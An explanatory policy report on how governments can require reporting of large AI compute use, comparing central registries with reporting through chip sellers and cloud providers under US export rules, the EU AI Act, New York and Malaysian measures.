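# Mandatory reporting of large AI compute use: central registries or the firms that hold the records

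## What counts as a compute record, and who holds it

Mandatory compute reporting requires firms to tell a government who holds or uses large amounts of the computing power ("compute") that trains and runs advanced AI models. Regulators took an interest in compute because it is easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas a large AI system needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Outsiders can detect and count these chips, and a few firms dominate several steps of their manufacture.

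A government can get information about large AI compute use in two main ways. It can take reports from the firms that already have the records, chiefly chip sellers and cloud companies. Or it can set up a central registry, a separate database run by the government or an appointed body, and have firms copy into it what they know about chips, training runs or clusters (sets of chips that work as a single system). A third design leaves the records with the firms and gives the regulator an index of who holds what. Knowing what the records look like helps in choosing between these designs, because no single firm has all of them.

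### From the factory to the user

The basic unit is the primary record, which is the entry a firm makes in the course of its own business when a transaction happens, such as a sale, a lease or an hour of metered use. A record-holder is a firm that has such entries because it makes, sells, hosts or rents out computing power. Nvidia, for example, designs the H100, a chip that AI companies buy for their data centres, and pays others to make it.

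The fabricator, the factory that prints circuits onto silicon, records the customer, manufacturing process and quantity for each order, but has limited knowledge of what the chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, discussed this problem in January 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A factory can immediately verify the "node" (the generation of manufacturing process), but its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and even with the file it may struggle to work out the chip's performance. The agency had earlier told factories to be suspicious of any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. However, a customer could order a piece of silicon just under that count and pay a second firm to build it into a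 product over the legal limit.

That second firm is the packager, which assembles silicon and memory into a finished part and tests it. Its job sheet is the first record of the finished part. The packager can attest to the total number of transistors (roughly, density multiplied by area) and to whether the part contains high-bandwidth memory. It then usually returns the part to the designer or ships it where the designer directs, and knows nothing more about the buyer.

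The same 2025 rule required fabricators to file quarterly reports that give the designer, product name, model number if known, and quantity sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the duty on fabricators because few companies can make these chips, and those few can help verify a much larger number of designers and packagers. The reports cover only designers that the government has not yet vetted, so they are not a full count of AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon were on the vetted list from the start, so the H100 in this example does not appear in the quarterly reports.

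Nvidia's own records are much better on the technical side, since the company knows the exact model, its rated performance and how many it sold. Its invoices name the direct customer. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its accounts, separates direct customers (distributors, server makers, system integrators, and some cloud companies and AI developers) from indirect customers, who buy through them. One direct customer made up 22% of revenue in fiscal year 2026. If that customer builds servers for other people, the invoices for that 22% name an intermediary.

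Distributors and server makers can fill some of this gap, since they know which chips went into which machine and where they sent it, but only for their own shipments. According to *US to patch loopholes that allow China to buy banned AI GPUs*, a late 2024 Tom's Hardware article, Nvidia supplied large clients that built and sold servers, while sales to smaller intermediaries often escaped those firms' control and fed smuggling into China. More than 70 vendors there were openly advertising restricted processors. Each sale to a middleman would have left an ordinary invoice, which could have been accurate even if the chips were later smuggled.

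Once the server reaches a data centre, the operator has the best evidence of what is physically in the building, because it holds an equipment inventory, power bills and network logs. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose AI chip imports and power use. But if an operator only rents out floor space and electricity, the machines belong to a tenant, and the operator's records do not cover the tenant's customers.

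The tenant may be a compute provider, a firm that rents out computing power. These include the large clouds, newer clouds that specialise in AI, and resellers. A provider keeps billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from ordinary running of a model and to estimate how much computation a job used. To establish what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, the provider would need direct access to the customer's code and data.

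Renting also ends the paper trail that the chip has left so far, because no hardware moves to the user and so no shipping document exists. For the same reason, the US government advised for years that selling computing capacity fell outside export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. The government changed its position only in November 2026.

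A reseller rents computing capacity in bulk and sells it in smaller lots, so the provider's bill names the reseller, and only the reseller's bill names the next customer. That customer may be training a model for someone else. The November 2026 US rule is meant to address such arrangements. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as covering customers that train or provide models for companies in restricted countries, as well as affiliates whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

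Only the final user, at the end of the chain, can know for certain which jobs belonged to which model and how much computation the model took in total if the work ran on several clouds. But the user's record is self-reported, and Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies have growing incentives to obscure such figures.

The links are often parts of the same firm. Meta, for example, provides computing power mostly to itself. Where one company owns the data centre and trains the model, there is no sale or lease, and the only trace of use is an internal log that no outside party ever had reason to check. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply in that case, so that an AI company cannot escape them by classing its usage as internal. That seems right in principle, but a system based only on commercial transactions would not cover some frontier AI development.

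### Capacity and use

Capacity is the number of chips that someone holds or can access. Use is the number of operations those chips perform. Sales ledgers and equipment inventories measure capacity, and a provider's meter measures use. Their different units cause a fair amount of confusion.

Compute use is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that EU law presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. American measures have tended to set the threshold at 10²⁶. Figures like these are called reporting thresholds because compute use above them must be reported.

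Capacity, in US export law, comes in total processing performance, or TPP. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a tariff proclamation, sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the input numbers in bits. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The rate is the highest the manufacturer publicly claims, so anyone with the data sheet can calculate a chip's TPP without running it.

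Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of many chips. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply a foreign data centre that the supplier knows will give companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this threshold into numbers of chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so 758 of them, or 95 servers of eight, exceed it. With Nvidia's later B300, the number falls to 223 chips, which fit in four racks. A record of the number of chips is therefore almost useless unless it also names the model.

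To get from that capacity to an amount of use takes three further steps and two assumptions.

1. Divide by the bit length. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.
2. Multiply by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose 40%. That leaves 3 × 10¹⁷ a second.
3. Multiply by time. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

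This is a little under a quarter of the EU's figure and about 2% of the American one. A firm that ran the 758 chips continuously would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after 386 days and 10²⁶ after more than ten years. To reach those totals within the 90 days, it would need roughly 3,250 and 32,500 H100s respectively. So the US capacity threshold covers much smaller customers than either FLOP threshold does, at least over a single quarter.

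The answer is quite sensitive to the assumptions:

| What the 12 million TPP is doing | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit work at 40% of peak | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 386 |
| 16-bit work at 20% of peak | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 772 |
| 8-bit work at 40% of peak | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 193 |
| Standing idle | 0 | never |

Nothing in a sales record distinguishes these rows. At best, a capacity figure puts a ceiling on use, and a loose one.

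Capacity records that were correct when made can also go out of date, because chips can stay in the same rack while their use changes completely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, requires the owner or operator of a foreign data centre to get a licence if the centre starts selling significant computing power to restricted companies after the chips have arrived. The exporter's file from the day of sale would not show that change. An earlier licensing rule for chip sales to China, in the Federal Register (2026), divides knowledge of shipments and knowledge of use between two parties. It caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped for use in the United States, and leaves the recipient of the chips to screen remote users.

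The choice of what a report describes matters as much as the choice of unit. A facility report describes a building, its chips and its power. A customer report describes a person or company and relies on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller establishes a client's identity, ownership and purpose before and during the service. A training-run report describes the making of one model. These reports are hard to convert into one another because one building serves many customers, a customer can rent in several buildings, and a training run may span months and more than one provider.

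Training runs are the hardest of these to reconstruct from outside. Erben and colleagues describe two ways to measure one. The hardware-based method uses chips, time and utilisation, as in the sum above, and a compute provider could do much of it from its own logs. The parameter-based method uses the model's design. A common rule of thumb is six operations per adjustable parameter for each unit of training text, and only the developer has those numbers. The developer also has to decide what belongs in the total, since modern models learn partly from material that other models generated. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exceptions, but a cloud bill doesn't show which computation meets that definition.

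### Who files, where the data sit, who may search

People arguing about "reporting" versus "a registry" tend to conflate three choices: who files the report, where the data are stored, and who may search them. Each can be settled without settling the others.

Fabricators file a quarterly report with the government on chip designers, using details the designers give them. The government keeps these reports, so reporting by a firm that holds the records can still produce a central collection.

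The November 2026 rule requires reports to the government in some cases and leaves records with firms in others. For certain chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, it waives the licence if the recipient is a US-headquartered company, on condition that the government receives a monthly report. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product and its stock code, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Apart from the parent companies and the export classification, this is roughly the information on an invoice. Under the data-centre control, a chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, which stays with the firm unless the agency asks for it. If the data centre refuses to supply this information,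 the refusal counts as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before going ahead.

Heim and colleagues treat keeping records and reporting them as related but separate jobs for a compute provider. Sastry and colleagues list mandatory reporting by cloud providers and developers as one policy option and an international chip registry as another, without endorsing either.

Who may search the records gets the least attention of the design choices, but it may be what firms care about most. The same monthly file in a central registry could be open to a single export-control office, several domestic agencies or foreign governments. If the records stay with firms, a regulator could get access only by specific request, or could use a standing index to find out which firm to ask. In both arrangements, an investigator needs an audit trail, meaning linked and dated records that let an outsider reconstruct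 what happened and who changed what. If the seller identifies a server by serial number and the cloud provider uses an internal code, the investigator can't trace the server once it enters the data centre, regardless of who holds the records.

Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud provider could therefore fill a central registry from records they already keep. The disagreement is over whether a second copy of those records, and a separate legal duty to file them, would give a regulator anything it could not get from the originals.

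## Who must report large AI compute under current law

American export law does not require anyone to report large AI compute use as such. It requires licences for certain shipments of AI chips, and in a few cases it lets a supplier file a report instead. The reports the US government receives are by-products of this system and cover a rather odd selection of the world's computing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the main rule on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect at once and BIS takes comments afterwards. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so some details may still change.

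### When a supplier needs a licence

The new section 744.24 of the US Export Administration Regulations requires a supplier to get a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips or servers are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power.

The restricted countries are Macau and the places under a US arms embargo. Katten lists 24 embargoed places, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers affiliates and intermediaries, so it still applies when a Chinese firm rents through a Singapore subsidiary.

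The 12 million TPP threshold applies to the computing power these customers can access, not to the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 chips and no restricted customers needs no licence, while a much smaller site that rents 758 H100s to a Chinese company does. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's capacity between buildings, because the rule adds up "linked data centres" that share work over a network. It is less clear whether the rule also adds up the access of separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, they have about 12.7 million TPP together but only half of that each. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that restricted companies receive, in the plural, whereas Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group.

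In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS has specified what a supplier should collect to show that it lacks knowledge. The supplier's file on the data centre's customer checks must show whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the check covers control as well as ownership, so a list of shareholders may not be enough.

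The presumption gives the seller, who could otherwise stay ignorant and ship, a strong reason to ask questions. If paperwork is missing, the seller needs a licence unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Data centres that want American chips therefore have a commercial reason to check their customers, even if they have no other dealings with the US government.

The supplier must keep its file on the customer checks for five years, the general retention period for export records under Part 762 of the regulations.

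### The reports that replace a licence

Section 743.10, a separate part of the rule, requires the monthly report on chips for American companies and their subsidiaries in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The report replaces the licence that other recipients in those countries now need because BIS sees an elevated risk that someone will divert the chips.

Law firms' summaries differ on who must file the report. Katten's list of key points names the American recipient, but its detailed explanation names the exporter. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also names the exporter, and WilmerHale refers to the supplier. Morrison Foerster gives the fullest version, in which the duty falls on whoever exports the chips, re-exports them from another country or transfers them within one. This reading is almost certainly right, because it fits the neighbouring sections of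 the regulations, where the exporting firm generally files. It also limits what the report can contain, since the recipient, not the supplier, knows what happened to the chips after the sale.

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a firm that ships on the last day of a month has almost no time to prepare it. In practice the data will have to come straight from the sales system. The contents are close to those of an invoice. The fields that the National Law Review lists do not include a serial number. The report gives the product, its stock code and the quantity, so BIS can learn that a company received 500 units of a certain chip. If an inspector later finds a chip of that model in Shenzhen, BIS can't determine from the report whether it was among the 500.

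BIS's *Part 743*, the chapter of the regulations on special reports, already requires serial numbers for exports of high-performance computers to certain countries and for large exports of thermal imaging cameras. The chapter also sets a precedent for avoiding duplicate reports, because BIS takes all the information it needs on conventional arms from the export declarations that firms submit anyway.

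A different report applies to recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to rank products or posts. If a data centre provides computing power to a restricted company exclusively for such a system, section 744.24 requires no licence, so long as the supplier submits a report online. According to Katten, the report lists the customer, the total TPP provided and the checks the supplier carried out. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

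This is the closest thing in the rule to a report on cloud use, because it names the customer who rents the chips and states how much capacity that customer gets. But it applies only to the type of use that BIS considers least dangerous. Katten notes that a passage in the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by giving operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence. It recommends confirming that the exemption is available before relying on it. BIS has published filing instructions and warns that they may change.

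To see how these duties fit together, suppose a server maker has 1,000 H100s to sell, with an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. What it has to send BIS under the rule depends on the buyer:

- If an American cloud company buys the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia and has no restricted customers, the sale goes into the monthly report.
- If a Malaysian operator buys them for the same town, the server maker must apply for a licence.
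- If a German operator with purely European customers buys them, the server maker sends nothing. It keeps its file on the operator's customer checks.
- If the German operator will rent all of them to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations, the server maker submits the recommender report.
- If an operator in Texas buys them, the server maker sends nothing, because it has exported nothing.

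The Texan case is the largest gap for AI governance. According to the National Law Review, the rule does not cover computing power rented from a data centre inside the United States, even if a Chinese company rents it. Nor does the rule cover an American developer that trains a model in the United States.

### Chip factories and packagers

Under the January 2025 rule on chip fabricators, reports also take the place of licences further up the supply chain. The rule presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The fabricator can overcome this presumption in several ways, most of which depend on who designed the chip.

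If BIS has individually approved the designer, as it has Nvidia, the fabricator files nothing. If the designer is only "authorised", meaning it meets general criteria in the regulations, the fabricator must file a quarterly report. If the designer is neither, the November 2026 rule requires a licence for covered chips wherever they are going. Holland & Knight says a designer can now be authorised only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or a country on one of two lists of mostly allied states. Israel is on neither list, so Israeli designers without individual approval face immediate disruption.

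Besides product details and quantities, the quarterly report under section 743.9 must include a contact person at the designer and a customer-vetting form. The reporting quarters end in January, April, July and October, and the report is due within 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required companies to comply with the rule from 31 January 2025, and the first report was due by 31 May. Fabricators may send the report by email, with "Authorized integrated circuit designer" in the subject line. The emailed reports are not a searchable registry, although BIS could build one from the attachments.

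Section 743.9 does not require packagers to file their own quarterly reports. Instead, the rule lets certain fabricators and approved packagers attest to a chip's characteristics, which can show that the chip falls outside the controls. The November 2026 rule narrowed this option for designers from restricted countries, several other groups of countries and the five places with new licence requirements. A packager may therefore hold the best record of a chip's physical characteristics without having to report it regularly.

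### Can BIS regulate rented computing power?

Much of this depends on a contested reading of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips don't move, so BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover rented capacity.

The new rule avoids this by attaching the licence to the hardware. The argument is fairly conventional at the time of sale, because a chip crosses a border and BIS has long been able to restrict shipments based on how the recipient will use them. The duties discussed so far, including the monthly report and the supplier's file on customer checks, mostly apply at that point.

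The rule is harder to defend once the chips are already in a data centre. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", so an operator needs a licence even though no equipment has moved. It also requires data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to restricted companies to get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. WilmerHale points out that BIS has not identified which prohibition such a licence would lift, and doubts that the agency has statutory authority for every part of the rule.

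An older provision, section 744.23, requires a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. BIS now maintains that this always covered exports where a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke the requirement to come forward. On this reading, some firms have been violating the law since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable, which seems fair given BIS's previous advice. In guidance issued six months earlier, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for shipments for restricted companies, but it did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using their chips, as long as they otherwise complied with the regulations.

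Opponents of the rule can also argue that BIS asked for a change in the law when it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale takes this as an apparent sign that BIS thought it needed new powers. This isn't decisive, because an agency can want a clearer statute without conceding that it has no power under the old one, but it will hardly help BIS in court.

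The government may have been divided as well. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, unusual wording for an agency presenting its own regulation. WilmerHale reads this wording as evidence that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

The Remote Access Security Act had not become law as of 18 November 2026, despite support from both parties. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in Congress in May 2025. As introduced, it would require a way to verify the location of controlled chips, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. Bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

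Reporting duties on suppliers have a stronger legal basis than those on data centres. If a court rejected the wider reading of the law, requirements to report physical shipments would probably remain valid. A general duty on cloud providers to report their customers' use would need a different legal basis.

### The American reports that never became routine

The United States tried to create such a basis in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from two groups. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location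 and total computing power.

Under the order's interim thresholds, a model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A cluster was covered if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough internal networking. An H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a covered cluster would need about 100,000 of them. The 2026 licence threshold is about 130 times lower. The order was meant to find the few clusters that could train a frontier model, while the licence rule is meant to catch Chinese companies that rent a few racks.

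Two proposals followed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and have their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Of all the American measures, this came closest to relying on cloud companies to report training.

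In September 2024, after a pilot survey, BIS proposed collecting the executive order's reports on a regular schedule. American companies would have notified BIS each quarter if they were carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or if they planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. Developers and cluster owners, including companies such as Meta, would have reported directly to the government, whether or not they had ever bought or sold computing power in a recordable transaction.

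The Biden administration left office without finalising either proposal, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day, 20 January 2025. The cloud proposal kept part of its legal basis, because its identity checks go back to an order Trump signed in January 2021. The September proposal depended much more on Biden's order. The quarterly system never started, so we can't tell from either failure whether the reports would have worked.

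### Duties on developers in the EU and New York

The European Union puts the duty on the developer. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission when training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. It must do so within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of the company knowing that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notification can be due before training has finished. The company may argue in the notification that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size. The Commission publishes a list of the models that do pose such a risk.

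The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes the computation used for training, the training time and the energy consumption. The Commission receives a short notification about each large model, while the detailed record stays with the company unless the EU's AI Office asks for it. These duties have applied since August 2025, and they do not require a separate report from the cloud provider or chip seller.

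New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers of frontier models to register with the state. Its definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that mainly determines which companies must register. The register helps the state identify which developers to regulate, but it doesn't record individual training runs.

These duties cover cases that the American export rules do not, including training in a developer's own data centre. But the developer calculates the figure that decides whether it has to report, and no other firm's filing can be used to check that figure. For example, when an American company trains a model for the European market in its own Malaysian data centre, the chip supplier reports the quantity and TPP of the chips to BIS, and the company notifies the Commission that it has passed the FLOP threshold. If the company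 is large enough, it also registers in New York. Even if all three filings were accurate, an official who had them all couldn't tell whether those chips had trained that model.

### Malaysia

Malaysia regulates AI chips as an importer concerned about where they go next. In July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI, 2025) announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips needed a permit. The announcement relied on a provision under which firms must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice when they know or have reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods. Firms use the form in MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller* to report the chip model, manufacturer, country of origin, intended use and quantity, and any re-export authorisation from the country of origin. The directive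 remains in effect until further notice, and MITI (2025) warns of enforcement action against firms that make false declarations.

An export permit is of limited use if the government doesn't know which chips came in. Shortly after the American rule appeared, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips. The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the buyers. Malaysia wanted to create records in a public registry and check whether anyone later shipped the equipment elsewhere.

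The minister's reported remarks to parliament support the earlier report that Malaysia plans to collect information on chip imports. There is less evidence for the accompanying plan to make data centres disclose their power use, because the remarks concern only the chips. It is also unclear when either duty would start.

Malaysia's request shows how a central registry can depend on records that others hold. The names Johari wants are in the sales files of Nvidia and the server makers. From now on, many of them will also be in Washington, in the monthly reports for American recipients and the licence applications for everyone else. Malaysia could ask importers to file the same details again, or get them from the United States if BIS is willing and legally able to share them.

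The table lists the main duties and proposals, including those that have lapsed.

| Rule | Who files | What they report | Where the data go | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US section 744.24, remote access | Supplier, or data centre if its use of the chips changes | Licence application; supplier also keeps customer-check records | Application to BIS; records stay with the supplier unless BIS asks | In force since 19 November 2026 |
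| US section 743.10, five countries | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Parties and parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity, date; monthly | BIS | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| US recommender-system exemption | Supplier | Customer, aggregate TPP, checks carried out | BIS, online | In force, but scope uncertain |
| US section 743.9, chip fabrication | Fabricator | Designer, vetting form, products, quantity; quarterly | BIS | In force; first reports due May 2025 |
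| Executive Order 14110 | Developers and owners of large clusters | Training plans, security, test results; cluster location and power | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| US cloud proposal, January 2024 | Cloud providers | Foreign customers training certain large models | Commerce Department | Not finalised under Biden |
| US developer and cluster proposal, September 2024 | Developers and cluster owners | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations and large clusters; quarterly | BIS | Not finalised under Biden |
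| Chip Security Act | Exporters | Chips in the wrong place or with the wrong user | BIS | Bill, introduced May 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developer | Model above 10²⁵ FLOP, within two weeks | European Commission | In force since August 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Registration | New York State | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Malaysian chip permit | Firm exporting or transhipping chips | Model, maker, origin, intended use, quantity | MITI | In force since July 2025 |
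| Malaysian import records | Not settled | Importers of AI chips; possibly power use | Public registry | Announced |

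## The case for reporting through cloud providers and chip sellers

The reports that current law requires do not link chips to the models trained on them. A cloud provider could often link them, because it knows which customer used which hardware and for how long. People who favour reporting through the firms that hold the records want governments to use that information, and what chip sellers know about shipments, before building their own database.

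*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that the US government make compute providers check the identity of any customer renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. Providers would keep records of these customers and report those that matched a high-risk profile. Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 so that providers would also estimate how much computation a customer has used, check whether the customer is training a model, and be able to cut off customers who break the rules.

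### Why providers already have the records

Compute providers already hold much of the information a regulator would want, because they need it to run their business. They keep records to bill customers, detect fraud, maintain their service, sell further products and meet legal duties. Heim and colleagues compiled their list of such records from the privacy policies of large and small providers and from conversations with the industry. Providers could report to the government by sending an extract from these records.

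The records are also fairly trustworthy because providers use them to bill customers. A provider loses money if it counts too few hours, and customers will complain if it charges them for too many. Heim and colleagues judge it highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter billing data, although customers can fake much of the personal and company information they submit. The incentive to bill accurately is weaker when the provider and the developer belong to the same company.

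Governments could also compare a provider's figure with the developer's own. Heim and colleagues wanted American providers to keep records on domestic as well as foreign developers, partly so that the government could check developers' reports. Those records would cover training runs inside the United States, which the export rules do not.

Providers can also limit or suspend an account at any time, whereas an exporter can't take back a chip once it's sold. Egan and Heim used this argument against a 2023 bill that would have stopped Chinese customers from renting controlled chips. They expected a complete ban to push those customers towards other suppliers or Chinese hardware. They preferred supervised access, with licences required for large rentals by companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign organisations.

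### From sign-up to report

If a company wanted to rent 10,000 H100s for 60 days, under Egan and Heim's scheme the provider would first collect its proof of incorporation, its tax number and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For each beneficial owner, meaning a person who has substantial control or holds at least 25% of the company, the provider would ask for a date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. It would check these details against official registers and sanctions lists. It would also ask what the computing power was for and look into any plan to sublet it.

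An honest company should already have most of these documents, since its bank will have asked for them. A determined impostor is harder to deal with. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. That would be excessive for ordinary cloud accounts but seems reasonable for the few customers who rent thousands of chips.

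A cloud provider would know from the contract, before the first day of use, that a customer had booked enough chips for a large training run. Egan and Heim point out that orders on the scale of 10,000 H100s cost tens of millions of dollars, usually involve a sales team, and need advance requests because chips are scarce. The provider still can't be sure in advance which customers will cross a threshold, because a customer's total computation builds up as it uses the chips.

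The provider meters usage during the rental. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how providers commonly charge for AI computing by the hour, minute or second of chip time, with separate charges for storage and network use. A customer that has reserved hardware pays whether or not the chips are busy, so the bill measures what the customer could have used. The provider then converts the hours into FLOP, works out whether the customer is training a model, and compares the result with the reporting threshold.

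Egan and Heim would set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that the provider can finish its identity checks before the customer reaches it. The provider would end access for any customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks. They expect borderline cases to be rare, because most customers use either far less computing power than a frontier developer or far more than the threshold.

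Successive versions of the proposal differ on what providers should report to the government. In 2023 Egan and Heim wanted reports on customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern. Heim and colleagues would let regulators require reports on large training runs, but otherwise suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

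Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a more routine system. Twice a year, providers would report each customer's total FLOP to BIS or an accredited auditor, with billing and utilisation records as evidence. The reports could cover only customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter in high-risk countries. Avellar and Grunewald designed the system to check compliance with possible limits on how much computing power foreign providers may sell, and they think it could be running in about a year.

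After the report, the provider keeps its file, including any decision to refuse service. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could get summary usage data on request, while detailed data stayed confidential unless an investigation or court case required it. If a model later caused serious harm, the records could help establish who trained it. Egan and Heim don't say how long providers should keep the records.

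### Turning chip-hours into FLOP

To convert chip-hours into FLOP, the provider multiplies them by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation. For the company in the example:

1. 10,000 chips × 24 hours × 60 days = 14.4 million chip-hours.
2. 14.4 million chip-hours × 3,600 = 5.18 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds.
3. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 989.5 trillion operations per second, the chips would perform 5.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the whole rental.
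4. At 40% utilisation, the total is 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills, and the peak speed from the data sheet, but utilisation is uncertain.

| Utilisation | FLOP in 60 days | Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.77 × 10²⁵ | not reached |
| 20% | 1.03 × 10²⁵ | 58 |
| 30% | 1.54 × 10²⁵ | 39 |
| 40% | 2.05 × 10²⁵ | 29 |
| 50% | 2.56 × 10²⁵ | 23 |
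| 100% | 5.13 × 10²⁵ | 12 |

The customer passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if utilisation is above 19.5%, so a provider that knows only that utilisation was between 30% and 50% can still tell that the customer passed it. The provider can also rule out, from the bill alone, that the customer reached the American figure of 10²⁶. Even with 8-bit numbers, which double the peak speed, the customer would need to run the chips at more than 97% of peak for two months to reach it.

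Timing is more sensitive to the utilisation estimate. Avellar and Grunewald would allow providers that can't measure utilisation to use a default figure. If the default is 20% and the customer actually achieves 40%, the provider's warning at 50% of the threshold would go off on day 29, the same day the customer actually crosses the full 10²⁵ FLOP.

Providers can estimate compute use more accurately by measuring what the hardware does. Heim and colleagues distinguish a "theoretical" budget, based on billing data and an assumed utilisation, from an "empirical" one, based on measurements from the equipment. Chips have counters that record the instructions they execute, and providers can also measure traffic between servers or electricity use. Electricity use is a rough guide because it doesn't rise linearly with performance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*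 (2025) describes compute accounting by meters on the chip itself, which would reduce the need to guess.

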